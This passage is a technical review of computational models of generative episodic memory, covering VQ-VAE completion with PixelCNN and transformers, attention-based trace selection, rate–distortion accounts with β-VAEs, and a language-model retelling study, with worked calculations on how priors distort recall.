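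Dropping every picture with the wrong digit has a large effect when only 5% of the image is kept. The trace then contains almost no information about the digit, so the PixelCNN has to make one up. If it generates the ten digits about equally often, only about one picture in ten will match the original digit and be counted.

Suppose the program stores 1,000 pictures of a 5 above circles at this level. Roughly 900 of the recalled pictures would show some other digit and be excluded from the scoring. The remaining 100 would show a 5 by chance, mostly with squares, because the model usually draws squares with a 5. The scoring would count those with squares as semantic recall of the 5, although nothing in the trace identified the digit.

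The low-level result is still useful, because generating many pictures and keeping only those with a 5 is a valid way to measure how strongly the network associates 5s with squares. This selection also has a parallel in the human test, where participants see the object on the screen when they choose a room. But at this level the simulation measures the prior, and its 5% condition is a poor model of someone who remembers a toaster and has forgotten the room. A trace of exactly 50%, with the upper part of the digit and none of the background indices, would be a closer model.

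At the higher levels, the same rule may make the share of semantic recalls understate how often the prior changed the picture. The PixelCNN has to complete the lower half of the digit as well as the background. Suppose the original is a 4 above circles instead of its usual squares, and its upper half could also belong to a 9, which usually appears with circles. With a row of circles in the trace, the model can finish the 4 and draw squares, or keep the circles and finish the digit as a 9. Both pictures are plausible but unfaithful, yet the first counts as a semantic recall, while the second is excluded because the model failed to remember the digit.

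### What class accuracy measures

Fayyaz and colleagues use a classifier to judge a recalled digit by its class because, they say, mean squared error is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. This is reasonable, since a 5 moved slightly to one side can have a large squared error even though a person would see the same digit. But this method counts any 5 as a correct recall of any other 5, even if the two look different.

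Identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A system could store only that label and have its decoder draw a new digit of that class each time. Its class accuracy would be close to 100%, even though it preserved none of the original strokes. The Bochum model stores much more than a label when it keeps 52% or 63% of the image, but the PixelCNN still generates some or all of the lower part of the digit, and class accuracy doesn't measure whether that part resembles the original handwriting.

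This matters less for the backgrounds, because there are only three patterns and getting the class right is nearly the same as getting the picture right. The results are therefore good evidence about whether the model recalls the right background, but weak evidence about how faithfully it recalls an individual digit.

Fayyaz and colleagues also used class accuracy to test the VQ-VAE without the PixelCNN. They trained some networks on the digits 0 to 4 and others on 5 to 9, then tested both on pictures with increasing amounts of noise. To identify the digits in the reconstructions, they used a classifier that recognised 98% of clean digits. The results are averages over ten runs with 10,000 test pictures each.

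At high noise levels, the outputs depended largely on the particular noise pattern, with a tendency towards 2, 3, 5 and 8. If the VQ-VAE had a strong prior over whole digits, a network trained on 0 to 4 should have turned very noisy pictures into those digits, but neither kind of network did. This is further evidence that the VQ-VAE's prior concerns small patches rather than whole digits.

The patches still have to suit the picture. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, networks trained on digits did much worse than networks trained on clothing. On digits, networks trained on clothing did slightly worse than those trained on digits at low noise and, to the researchers' surprise, better at high noise. The researchers suggest that pictures of clothing contain strokes like those in digits, whereas digits contain no large white areas.

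Quantization made the reconstructions more accurate on average but also made the errors more abrupt. As the noise increased, the plain autoencoder's output usually switched once from the right digit to a wrong one. With a codebook, the output switched back and forth several times, and the reconstructions of many test pictures switched at the same noise level. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that at certain levels the code for a piece of black background changes to one that suggests part of another digit. Because every test picture in a run had the same noise pattern, this would happen to many of them at the same level.

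### Training the prior for longer

In another experiment, Fayyaz and colleagues varied how well the PixelCNN had learned the training set. Using ordinary digits without backgrounds, they compared three ways of handling the missing part of the image: completion by a "strong" network trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training pictures), completion by a "weak" network trained for 3, and no completion, with the missing pixels set to black.

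At every attention level, the classifier recognised the strong network's pictures more accurately than the weak network's, and both did better than black pixels. A stronger prior therefore needs less of the image to reach the same accuracy. Fayyaz and colleagues put this memory saving at up to a factor of two, compared with about 30 for the VQ-VAE. At best, a trace of about 106 bits could replace the full 212-bit index matrix. The researchers expect completion to save much more with richer pictures and sequences of events, where more of the content is predictable.

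The weak network still predicted fairly well. Its categorical cross-entropy loss was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the strong one. If these are the usual averages per index in natural-log units, a network that gave all 20 codes the same probability would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. Most of the improvement over that baseline came in the first three epochs. The remaining difference of 0.1 per index adds up to 4.9 over a grid of 49, so the strong network gives the true index matrix about 130 times the probability that the weak one does, taking the geometric mean over test pictures.

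The PixelCNN receives nothing from the original except the trace, so its output cannot contain more information about the original than the trace does. But it can put that information into a form the classifier can use. Because the classifier trained on complete digits, it may fail on a digit with a black lower half even when the upper half is enough to identify it. A classifier trained on partial digits might recover some of the same accuracy without completion. The factor of two therefore measures how much less the system has to store for this classifier to identify the digit. The saving could be much smaller if the system had to reproduce the original strokes.

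Nor does the experiment reveal what a stronger prior does to unusual pictures, since ordinary digits have no incongruent backgrounds. In the previous section's example, a prior of 98% squares left circles at only 4.8% after one circle element. With a weaker prior of 60% squares, 20% circles and 20% triangles, the same element gives

5 × 0.2 / (5 × 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 55.6%

so circles would already be the most probable background. The weaker prior has a cost, though, because with no background elements it would be right about only 60% of ordinary 5s, compared with 98%.

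Longer training could make a real PixelCNN more certain that squares belong under a 5, which would make circles harder to recover. It might also make the network better at recognising and continuing a fragment of a circle, which would make circles easier to recover. Running the background experiment with networks trained for 3 and for 40 epochs would show which effect is larger. Until someone does this, the finding that a stronger prior improves recall applies only to pictures that fit the prior.

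### Tuned levels and emergent results

Zöllner and colleagues' experiment did not measure attention directly, so Fayyaz and colleagues used participants' confidence that they had seen an object as a stand-in for how much attention they had paid to it. Fayyaz and colleagues then adjusted the three attention levels until the simulated results resembled the human results at the corresponding levels of confidence.

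This explains the uneven spacing. Levels of 5%, 50% and 95%, for example, would have given the middle condition no background indices and the highest condition nearly all of them, so the jump in accuracy would have come between the second and third levels. The close match in how quickly episodic recall rises therefore partly reflects the choice of levels, and is not evidence that moderately confident people retain 52% of anything.

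Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the tuning does not explain everything. They call two results emergent: that wrong recalls occur at all for incongruent pictures, and that the ratio of wrong to semantic recalls matches the human data well. They were more cautious about the overall fit in their 2021 preprint, where they wrote that the model "does not yet have strong explanatory power" because of the freedom they had in matching the data. In the published paper, they omit this sentence but still say that they tuned the levels.

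The two emergent results carry different weight. Some wrong recalls are not very surprising in a model that draws every index at random, because an unlikely early draw can lead the rest of the background towards the third pattern. It is also unsurprising that semantic recalls outnumber them, because the training set always paired a digit with its congruent background. The proportion is more interesting, since nobody set it by hand. At the lowest level, however, it depends on q, which depends on how thoroughly the PixelCNN has learned the pairing. A network with more or less training might produce a different proportion and match the human data less well. The simulation would be stronger evidence if the match survived such changes, or if the same three levels also predicted the results of a new experiment.

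### Perfect storage and a fixed order

The program stores the selected indices without error, so a fragment of the circles is either present exactly or absent. Human memories can also fade or become mixed with others. In the simulation, a low attention level represents every reason a person might lack a detail, including that they never noticed it or have since forgotten it. A good fit to the human results can't distinguish between these explanations. Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the hippocampus and propose adding a network that stores sequences of patterns after a single exposure.

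The fixed order also limits the experiment, because the trace always starts at the top left and so the share of the image kept and the kind of content kept change together. No trace can include the background without the upper half of the digit, and a small trace cannot include the digit's most distinctive part if that part is near the bottom. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model would do better with ten indices from the digit and ten from the background than with 33 from the top. Fayyaz and colleagues put the backgrounds only in the lower half so that they could store a digit without its background. They proposed a transformer as the remedy, and their 2025 model uses one, so the fixed order no longer limits that model.

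Samarasinghe (2026), in *Zahra Fayyaz, yet another FOR PhD*, calls the model the cornerstone of many projects in the Bochum researchers' proposed centre on episodic memory.

Some of the model's predictions do not depend on the tuned levels. If a person's general knowledge changes considerably, Fayyaz and colleagues expect old memories to shift towards the new knowledge or become less accurate, which they suggest might partly explain why adults remember so little of early childhood. They also expect more semantic recall from people who are under stress when they try to remember, because they assume that stress temporarily blocks access to the stored traces.

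The first prediction would be easy to test in the simulation by keeping the old traces, retraining the PixelCNN on pictures in which 5s stand above triangles, and checking whether the old 5s are now recalled with triangles. The codebook would have to stay the same, because a trace consists only of code numbers. If retraining changed the entries they refer to, even a perfectly stored trace would decode into a different picture.

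## Later experiments with scattered gaps and chosen details

*Analysis of a Generative Model of Episodic Memory Based on Hierarchical VQ-VAE* (Reyhanian, Fayyaz and Wiskott, 2024) replaces the PixelCNN with a masked transformer, so the trace no longer has to be an unbroken run of indices from the top left corner. Most of the Bochum group's later experiments scatter the gaps at random, and one uses the transformer's predictions to decide which indices to keep.

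### Clues on every side

With a transformer, even a piece of circle in the bottom right corner can influence every gap. Models of this kind are not strictly autoregressive, because they do not predict the elements one after another. As a result, they can fill neighbouring gaps inconsistently. Suppose a trace fits squares and circles equally well and lacks two neighbouring indices. A PixelCNN samples the first and conditions on it when sampling the second, so the two usually match. A transformer that fills both gaps in one step samples them independently, so half the time one will belong to a square and the other to a circle. Filling the gaps over several rounds, as MaskGIT does, reduces the problem.

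Scattered gaps are also easier to fill than a single large one. Removing the lower half of an 8 × 8 grid leaves only the eight gaps in the fifth row touching a kept index. When 62% of the grid is hidden at random, a gap away from the edge has only about a 2% chance (0.62⁸) of having all eight neighbours missing. The percentages in the PixelCNN experiments are therefore not comparable with those in the later ones.

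A random mask also rarely removes every sign of an unusual feature. In a picture of a 5 above circles, hiding 62% of the indices at random would leave about 12 of the 32 background indices visible. In the earlier illustrative calculation, three visible background indices were enough to make circles the most probable background.

### Numbers divisible by three

Righetti and colleagues joined pairs of MNIST digits into two-digit numbers and trained their model only on numbers divisible by three. A number is divisible by three if the sum of its digits is, so 0, 3, 6 and 9 combine with one another, while 1, 4 and 7 combine with 2, 5 and 8 in either order. This gives 34 of the 100 numbers from 00 to 99. They held back 00, 36 and 72 for testing and trained on the other 31.

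This rule constrains a picture less than the rule about backgrounds did. A 5 always stood above squares, but a 3 as the first digit still leaves four possibilities for the second. The transformer could also make an unusual number conform in more than one way. If the original is 37, it could change the 7 to produce 39 or change the 3 to produce 87.

The program hid a random share of each code, decoded the result with or without completion, and passed it to a classifier trained to recognise single digits. Righetti and colleagues counted recognition as reliable at an accuracy of at least 80% for one digit and 64% for both digits together.

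| What the classifier had to recognise | Completion | Highest masking level that met the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Second digit | None | 25% |
| Second digit | Yes, with the first digit fully hidden | 54% |
| Second digit, in numbers that obey the rule | Yes, with both digits masked equally | 62% |
| Both digits, in numbers that obey the rule | Yes, with both digits masked equally | 63% |

When the first digit is fully hidden, the transformer cannot use it to narrow down the second. It can still use what it has learned about how a digit's strokes continue, which raises the limit from 25% to 54%. A partly visible first digit adds only eight more percentage points. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from knowledge of handwriting rather than from the rule about pairs.

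On the two-digit test, numbers that broke the rule scored about 19 points lower at the critical masking level, or roughly 45%. Without completion, accuracy was about 10%, so completion helped even with the unusual numbers, though less than with the ordinary ones. Both digits of 37 are ordinary, and the transformer can restore their strokes as it would in any other number. Only its knowledge of which digits go together makes 37 harder to complete correctly. An unusual picture usually breaks just some of the regularities a model has learned, and the prior can still help with the rest.

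The transformer also did well on the three numbers held back from training, which Righetti and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned the rule. It had at least learned more than a list of 31 pairs. But the training set contained 3 followed by 0, 3 and 9, and 6 preceded by 0, 6 and 9. To recall 36, the transformer only had to treat 0, 3, 6 and 9 as one group, which is much simpler than learning to divide by three.

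### How much depends on the threshold

The critical level of 62% is the point where the accuracy curve crosses 80%, a threshold that nothing in the experiment specifically supports. Requiring 90% accuracy would have lowered the critical level, and requiring 70% would have raised it.

Nor does the 63% from the two-digit test confirm the figure independently. The threshold of 64% is 80% squared. Let a(p) be the accuracy for one digit at masking level p, and r the threshold. If errors in the two digits are independent, the chance of getting both right is a(p)², and

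a(p)² = r² exactly when a(p) = r

The two tests would then give the same critical level for any threshold. They nearly do, which is evidence that the errors are close to independent, and Righetti and colleagues interpret it that way.

The 25% limit also depends on the classifier, which had learned from complete digits, as in the 2022 experiments. Righetti and colleagues accept that someone could train a network to read the incomplete traces directly, but reply that it would have to learn the same regularities as the transformer. This matters to them because they use the gap between 25% and 62% to support a philosophical theory of memory. *Remembering without (representational) memory* (Fayyaz, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) sets out that theory at greater length.

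The researchers estimate that, at the critical level, the trace contains 3.16% of the information in the original image. They compressed the images and codes with an ordinary zip program, compared the file sizes, and multiplied the size of the full code by the share kept. This leaves out the space needed to record which positions the trace covers, although the researchers mention that a random mask can make the file larger. With 63% hidden, the positions could take up to 0.95 bits per grid entry, compared with about 1.6 bits for the kept codes if they came from the 2022 model's 20-code codebook. A program could save most of the space used for positions by applying the same random mask to every picture. File size is also a rough measure of content. The recalled images took up more space than the originals because the decoder had added shades of grey to pictures that were almost purely black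 and white.

### Why recalled digits look more alike

Righetti and colleagues also measured *prototypicality*, or how close a recalled item is to the average member of its class. For each digit class, they calculated how much each pixel's grey value varied across pictures. The original pictures varied most, those decoded from the complete code varied less, and those recalled from a trace with 63% hidden varied least.

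Some of the first drop may have little to do with typical shapes. A decoder that softens the edges of strokes will reduce the variation in grey values even if it leaves every stroke in place. The second drop is better evidence, because both sets of pictures went through the same decoder and differ only in how much of the code the transformer supplied.

The drop may reflect how the transformer fills gaps. Over many traces, random samples from an exact posterior would vary as much as the originals. A model that favours the most probable code at each gap would produce less variety, with fewer odd loops and slants. Imperfect training could have the same effect. Class accuracy would not reveal the loss in either case.

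### A judgement that changes the completion

In the experiments so far, what the model adds depends on its training and on the trace. In *Modelling the Effect of Audience Tuning on Generative Episodic Memory*, Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues (2025) also included the influence of someone else's opinion.

Psychologists call the simulated effect saying-is-believing. Participants read an ambiguous description of a person and then describe that person to an audience whose attitude they already know. They tend to adjust the description to suit the audience, and when they later try to recall the original text, their memory has shifted in the same direction. The shift is weaker if they did not trust the audience's judgement.

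The simulation used ambiguous digits in place of the text. A separate generative network produced shapes partway between two digits, and the researchers selected those that a classifier could not clearly assign to either, such as one with a probability of 0.5 for a 3 and 0.4 for an 8. One reading stood for a positive judgement of the person and the other for a negative one. The program encoded the picture and kept a random part of it, as before. The transformer then received this trace along with the audience's judgement and used both to complete the picture.

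In terms of Bayes' rule, the judgement changes the prior. If d is the digit, k the trace and a the audience's judgement, then

p(d | k, a) ∝ p(k | d) p(d | a)

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence in the trace favours a 3 over an 8 by 5 to 4, and that the judgement makes an 8 three times as likely as a 3 before that evidence is considered. Ignoring the other digits, the probability of an 8 rises to about 71%. With a clear picture of a 3, where the evidence is 49 to 1, the same judgement would raise the probability of an 8 to only about 6%. This is why the stimuli have to be ambiguous, both in the simulation and in the experiments on people.

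The recalled pictures shifted towards the audience's judgement, and the simulation reproduced the main pattern of the human results. In control runs without the bias, the ratings of the recalled pictures stayed near zero, which is neutral. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that the bias is essential to the effect. This is almost certainly true within their model, because nothing else in it favours one audience over the other. The simulation shows that a biased completion is enough to produce such a shift, but not that people's memories shift for the same reason. The researchers point out that the human data include only the final answers, so it is unclear whether details faded or the person's judgement changed. They propose asking participants for their own opinion before they speak to the audience.

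The result shows that completion errors can also come from what else the model receives at recall. Depending on that input, the same stored indices and the same training can lead to a 3 on one occasion and an 8 on another, so this source of error can't be found by examining only the trace and the training set.

### Larger pictures

Handwritten digits are small and have few parts. Reyhanian and colleagues wanted more realistic pictures, so they moved to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also gave the VQ-VAE two levels, each with its own codebook. The encoder first produces a detailed grid, then derives a smaller, coarser grid from it. INI's project page, *Hierarchical Computational Modeling of Generative Episodic Memory*, compares this arrangement to the hierarchy of the visual cortex.

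The percentage kept is harder to interpret when a network has two levels. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (Reyhanian and Wiskott, 2026) reports that the 2024 study found that making the lower level depend on the upper one can shift information needed for reconstruction to the upper level. Hiding half of each grid could then remove quite different amounts of the picture in two networks with seemingly identical designs.

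Reyhanian and Wiskott doubted that the second level makes reconstruction more accurate, since all its information comes from the first. They compared a two-level network with a single-level one on photographs of 256 × 256 pixels. The two-level network had grids of 64 × 64 and 32 × 32, with 128 numbers at each position. The single-level network had only the 64 × 64 grid but 160 numbers at each position, so both encoders produced 655,360 numbers before quantization.

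The single-level network had higher reconstruction error mainly because it left many codebook entries unused. The researchers initialized the entries with real encoder outputs, replaced those rarely selected during training, and used more entries with fewer numbers in each. After that, the difference in error almost disappeared.

They did not test completion and leave open whether a hierarchy helps when a model generates pictures. Their result matters here because reconstruction error limits recall even when the trace holds every index.

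### Choosing what to keep

Random masking does not distinguish empty background from the crossbar of a 7. In *Attention rules Episodic Memory*, Fayyaz and colleagues again used the numbers divisible by three and compared random selection with two methods meant to keep the parts that are hardest for the transformer to predict.

For each position, the transformer outputs one score for every code. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

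pₗ = exp(sₗ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If the transformer gives three possible codes for a gap scores of 6, 1 and 0, the first code has a probability of 99%. At a second gap, scores of 2, 1 and 1 give the first code only 58%. The transformer would probably fill the first gap correctly by itself, so the program does better to store the index for the second. Fayyaz and colleagues use low scores, or logits, as a sign of this uncertainty. The sign is imperfect, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 6, 5 and 5 also give 58%, although the top score is as high as at the first gap.

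In *selective* attention, the program gives the transformer the entire code once and keeps the positions with the lowest scores. *Additive* attention starts from a fully masked grid. The program reveals the position with the lowest score, runs the transformer again with that position visible, and repeats this until the trace reaches the intended size. The researchers compare this to saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make across a scene. Additive attention takes longer because the transformer runs again after every step.

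Random selection gave the lowest accuracy at every masking level, selective attention did considerably better, and additive attention did best. The benefit was greatest for incongruent numbers, and the gap between congruent and incongruent numbers was widest under random selection. The paper ranks the methods in its text but doesn't give error rates there. All three methods keep the same number of indices at a given masking level, so the differences come from which indices they keep. The attention level or masking level alone is therefore not enough to predict how badly the prior will distort an unusual picture.

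The additive method did better even though it chooses without having seen the whole picture. A likely reason is overlap between neighbouring indices, although the paper does not test this. Suppose two indices always match. With the whole code visible, each looks easy to predict from the other, so the selective method may discard both, leaving neither in the trace. The additive method can reveal one, and the other can then be predicted from it.

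A trace of chosen indices normally has to record their positions as well as their codes, but the additive method needs only the codes. Each choice depends only on the indices already revealed, so a decoder with the same transformer can repeat the choices in order and work out where each code belongs.

Choosing by uncertainty can fail, however, when the transformer is confident but wrong. In FOR 2812's *Welcome to GEM 2025* (2025), the programme of a memory conference in Bochum, Fayyaz and colleagues explain that the same transformer selects the indices and later fills the gaps. The same error may therefore affect both steps. In the example of the 5 above circles, a transformer that had seen squares under every 5 would predict squares with high confidence, and the additive method would be unlikely to select indices from the background. The circles would stay out of the trace, and the transformer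 would later fill in squares.

The number task doesn't expose this weakness much, because the first digit never determines the second. The transformer's prediction is still split among three or four digits, so under the additive method it is still useful to reveal part of the second digit, even when that digit breaks the rule. Repeating the comparison on digits with backgrounds would be a harder test. A program that stored the details where a confident prediction had failed, as some models of the hippocampus do, would store the circles, but it would first have to check the prediction against the picture.

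Fayyaz and colleagues found similar but smaller improvements on ImageNet photographs, using a much larger network. The selection of details was diffuse early in training and became more precise as the transformer's predictions improved. The paper is less consistent about prototypicality. Its abstract lists less prototypical traces among the findings, but in the main text the researchers say only that they expect selective and additive attention to produce less prototypical memories.

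Other researchers have used human gaze to select the details. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) introduces MetamerGen, an adaptation of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. MetamerGen receives image features from the spots where a viewer's eyes rested and from a blurred copy of the whole scene, which represents peripheral vision, and it generates the rest. Many of the results were scene metamers, the paper's term for different pictures that viewers understand in the same way. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Probing scene understanding in long-term memory using generative models*, apply a similar model to memory and look for generated scenes that people confuse with pictures they saw earlier.

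This test differs from asking a classifier to name a digit. A generated scene can pass even if it gets wrong every detail the viewer never took in. A pass is evidence of what the viewer's memory lacked, and the picture may be no closer to the original than the squares were to the circles.

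## Models that store a compressed summary and add surprising details

The Bochum models keep some parts of a picture and lose the rest. Fayyaz and colleagues expect fairly faithful recall if a program only compresses a picture, and at least plausible recall if it also drops parts. But several other models of memory use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which typically reduces the whole picture to one short list of numbers. These models compress so heavily that compression alone can replace an unusual detail with a usual one.

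### One vector for the whole picture

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, used 20 numbers per picture. For each number, the encoder computes a mean and a variance, and the program draws a value from the bell curve they define. The decoder turns the 20 values into a picture. Training reduces the loss

L = −E[log p(x | z)] + β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

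where x is the picture and z the list of numbers. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution for this picture, q(z | x), lies from a fixed bell curve p(z) that is the same for every picture. A large β keeps the two close together, so z can carry little information about the particular picture. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and in a β-VAE the experimenter chooses the value.

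The Bochum program copies each kept index unchanged into the final grid. A VAE can't do this because its decoder computes every pixel from the same 20 numbers, using weights it learned from the training pictures. It therefore redraws even the ordinary parts of a picture. If the 20 numbers don't distinguish a 5 above circles from a 5 above squares, the circles disappear, even though the encoder received the whole picture.

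In *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, Bates and Jacobs (2020) trained β-VAEs of different capacities on 10,000 computer-drawn potted plants that varied in leaf width and leaf angle. High-capacity networks produced near copies of the plants, while low-capacity networks produced blurred versions. At almost zero capacity, the output was nearly the average of the whole data set, whatever the input.

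A PixelCNN with an empty trace has just as little information about the original, but it generates a sharp new picture that is more plausible than the blur. If the PixelCNN had learned the distribution exactly, that picture would have twice the blur's expected squared error, by the factor-of-two result for random samples.

### Why distortion can be the best use of limited memory

Nagy and colleagues and Bates and Jacobs both argue that such distortions are what an efficient memory should produce. They start from rate–distortion theory, which asks for the lowest average error possible with a limited number of bits:

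D(R) = min E[d(x, x̂)], subject to I(x; x̂) ≤ R

Here d measures how serious an error it is to recall x as x̂, and the mutual information I is the number of bits of information the output contains about the original.

In one condition, Bates and Jacobs drew leaf widths from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For a single quantity like this, with squared error as the cost, the problem has an exact solution. If μ is the mean and σ² the variance, the lowest average error is D = σ² × 2^(−2R), and the best code returns on average

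μ + (1 − D/σ²)(x − μ)

| Bits stored | Average squared error, all plants | Average recalled width when the true width is 30 | Variance of recalled widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 35 | 75 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 30.3 | 98.4 |

With one bit, a plant of width 30 is recalled as 35 on average, and recalled plants vary less than real ones. A program could remove this bias by stretching the recalled widths away from the mean, but this would raise the average error from 25 to 33.3. With the bias left in, the expected error is 18.8 for a typical plant of width 50 and 43.8 for an unusual one of width 30. Stretching would reduce the error for unusual plants but increase it for typical ones, which are much more common.

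The best code depends on the choice of d. Bates and Jacobs give the example of edible and poisonous plants, where confusing two edible plants does little harm but mistaking a poisonous one for an edible one does a great deal. If d reflects that difference, the best low-capacity code pulls recalled plants towards the typical member of their category, even if all plants are equally common. A different d would favour a different code. For example, if someone needs to know which background was behind the 5, the memory should use bits to store the background.

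Nagy and colleagues define the features that matter as those the generative model represents in its latent variables, the numbers in z. This is a reasonable guess about how human memory works, but it makes the argument partly circular. If the digit always predicted the background, the model never needed a separate variable for the background, so losing the circles counts as unimportant. The theory can then explain why the error happens, but it can't show that the error was worth making. Nagy and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that the ability to reconstruct the data becomes critical when a learner doesn't yet know which features matter.

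In *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory*, Nagy, Orbán and Wu object that rate–distortion accounts assume the regularities in experience are known and unchanging, and leave out surprising experiences. This is a serious gap in a theory of event memory, because a surprising event may be the first sign that the regularities have changed.

The digit experiments left open whether a better-trained prior makes unusual pictures harder to recall. Nagy and colleagues' chess experiment offers evidence on this. They trained β-VAEs on different fractions, from 0.1% to 90%, of about 250,000 positions from real games, then tested recall of real positions and of positions with the pieces shuffled. Accuracy rose with more training data for both, though much more slowly for shuffled positions, so the stronger prior did not make those harder to recall.

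This is only weak reassurance about the 5 above circles. The researchers added 10,000 random boards to every training set, and in the smallest set these outnumbered the real positions by about 40 to 1. A shuffled board also keeps the pieces of a real game, so learning which pieces tend to survive together still helps. Finally, shuffling breaks the usual patterns everywhere at once, whereas the upper half of a 5 strongly suggests one particular wrong background.

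In another simulation, VAEs trained on Wikipedia extracts had to recall lists of related words from which the most obvious word was missing. As compression increased, the networks recalled fewer of the listed words, while false recall of the missing word rose and then fell to almost nothing. A network can make this error only if its code retains the theme of the list, and the strongest compression removed even the theme. Each value of β had its own network, so these results don't show how a single memory fades. Nagy and colleagues note that a heavily compressed code might use information that a lightly compressed one has discarded.

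### A fast memory that trains a slow one

In the Bochum experiments, the researchers trained the prior first and stored pictures afterwards. Spens and Burgess instead model how the memories themselves could form the prior. They represent the hippocampus with a Hopfield network, which stores whole patterns and retrieves the closest one from a partial or noisy cue. The network memorises each picture after one exposure. Given random noise, it also settles on stored pictures, which they use as a model of replay during rest. They stored 10,000 pictures, replayed 10,000, and trained a VAE, representing the neocortex, on the replayed pictures. The VAE could then reconstruct pictures without the Hopfield network.

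The VAE's versions of handwritten digits varied less within each class than the originals did. Spens and Burgess measured this by pixel variance, as Righetti and colleagues later did, so some of the drop may again be due to blur. The latent codes of the recalled digits are better evidence, because they formed tighter clusters than those of the originals.

They also tested simple coloured scenes with an object in the middle, shown from unusually near or far. They made the distant views by adding a margin that shrank the object to 80% of its normal size, and the close views by cropping the edges so that the object grew to 120%. The VAE enlarged the object in the distant views and shrank it in the close ones, much as people misremember the boundaries of photographs.

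No region of these scenes was missing, although the program had set a random tenth of the values to zero. The error affected the scale of the whole picture, including parts the encoder had received. It is less clear whether the network encoded the unusual distance and then gave it too little weight, or could not encode it because the training views did not include it. If it could not, the shift comes from a limit of the code, like the one that made Fayyaz and colleagues give up an ordinary VAE.

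### Writing the surprises back in

Spens and Burgess's extended model stores exceptions as well as the summary. The program passes a new picture through the trained VAE and compares the output with the original, pixel by pixel. Wherever the difference exceeds a threshold, it stores the original pixel. The Hopfield network binds these pixels to the VAE's 20 numbers. At recall, the decoder draws its picture from the 20 numbers, and the program writes the stored pixels over it. If gᵢ is the decoder's value for pixel i and τ the threshold, the recalled pixel is

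x̂ᵢ = xᵢ if |xᵢ − gᵢ| > τ, and gᵢ otherwise

If the Hopfield network retrieves the trace exactly, no pixel can be wrong by more than the threshold τ. A random mask does not guarantee this, because it may hide the part that the prior gets wrong. When τ is zero, recall is perfect, but the prior saves no storage.

Spens and Burgess tested this on 100 scenes to which they had added white squares of varying opacity, which the VAE had not learned to expect. They tried five thresholds, and with each increase the program stored fewer pixels and made larger errors. The recalled scenes also became more typical and lost more of the squares. Suppose the VAE correctly predicts a mid-grey wall with a value of 0.5, where white is 1. A square with opacity α changes that value by 0.5α. At a threshold of 0.2, the program stores the square only if α is above 0.4, so fainter squares vanish from the recalled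 scene.

This method would also handle the 5 above circles, which the Bochum group's additive method would probably get wrong. If the VAE draws squares, the program stores the pixels where squares and circles clearly differ. But the decoder doesn't have the original, so it can't work out which pixels were chosen. The trace must therefore also record each stored pixel's position, which takes up to 12 bits per pixel in a 64 × 64 scene.

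Misleading context can still distort recall. When the program stored an ambiguous blurred shape with the summary code for a cube, it recalled something more like a cube, and the code for a sphere shifted the same shape towards a sphere. The misleading context here is part of the trace, whereas in the Bochum simulation of audience tuning the outside opinion entered at recall. Stored summaries can also go out of date, because the old 20 numbers gradually decode into worse pictures if the VAE continues to learn. Spens and Burgess suggest that the brain avoids this by storing more stable concepts, but their simulations store the numbers themselves.

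### Retelling a story from its gist

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) replaces the VAE with Mistral 7B, an autoregressive language model. A second, small network compresses a short story into one vector, which takes up a single token's space (a word or part of a word) in the model's input. The program then gives the model this vector and measures how badly the model predicts each phrase of the story. It stores the worst-predicted phrases with the vector, and the model later retells the story from both.

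When the program retold a story about a girl's visit to an aquarium, it kept the surprising detail that she took a nap on the way, but added that her favourite part was the shark tank. Another story said only that Jane overslept and arrived an hour late on her first day at work. When the program retold it from the vector alone, it added that she missed her alarm, struggled to find the building and got lost. These additions are plausible, and nothing in the text marks them as new.

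Across 500 stories, recall was least accurate when the model stored only the vector, more accurate when it also stored a few phrases, and most accurate when it stored the full story. Spens and Burgess measured accuracy by comparing numerical representations of the meanings of the original and recalled stories. Like class accuracy for digits, this measure is a lenient test of faithfulness, because a retelling can keep the general meaning while changing what happened.

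To see where the additions come from, the researchers trained five copies of the model, one each on Wikipedia articles about politics, health, the universe, sport and nature. Each copy then learned "The War of the Ghosts", the story from Frederic Bartlett's memory experiments, and retold it from its opening words. New words in the retellings matched the background topic. The copy trained on health added a doctor who bandaged a wound, and in the sport version the men played football. The copies differed only in their background articles, so this match is good evidence that the prior supplied the additions.

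This case differs somewhat from the five circles above because the program stored no separate trace of the story. The model's weights held both the story and the background, and the opening words were the only cue. Spens and Burgess also trained the model on the original text here, so none of these distortions came from the summary vector.

More new words appeared at higher sampling temperatures. The temperature is a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Suppose the only two candidates for the next word are the story's true word and a word typical of the background articles, and the true word scores 3 points higher. The background word has a probability of 0.2% at a temperature of 0.5, 4.7% at 1 and 11.9% at 1.5. Once the model has drawn it, the word becomes part of the context for everything that follows, so the word "football"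 can lead the model to describe a match. Some distortion remained even when the model always chose the most probable word, so random sampling is not the only cause. The topics of the new words are stronger evidence about the prior than the increase in their number, because a high temperature makes all unlikely words more common, including those that fit neither the story nor the background.

The model also changed how stories ended. Spens and Burgess cut some stories short and extended others past their natural conclusion. Retellings more often added an ending to the shortened stories and left out the extra material in the extended ones. One story stopped in the middle of Jake's audition for a band, and in the retelling he got into the band.

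### Less capacity or a shorter vector

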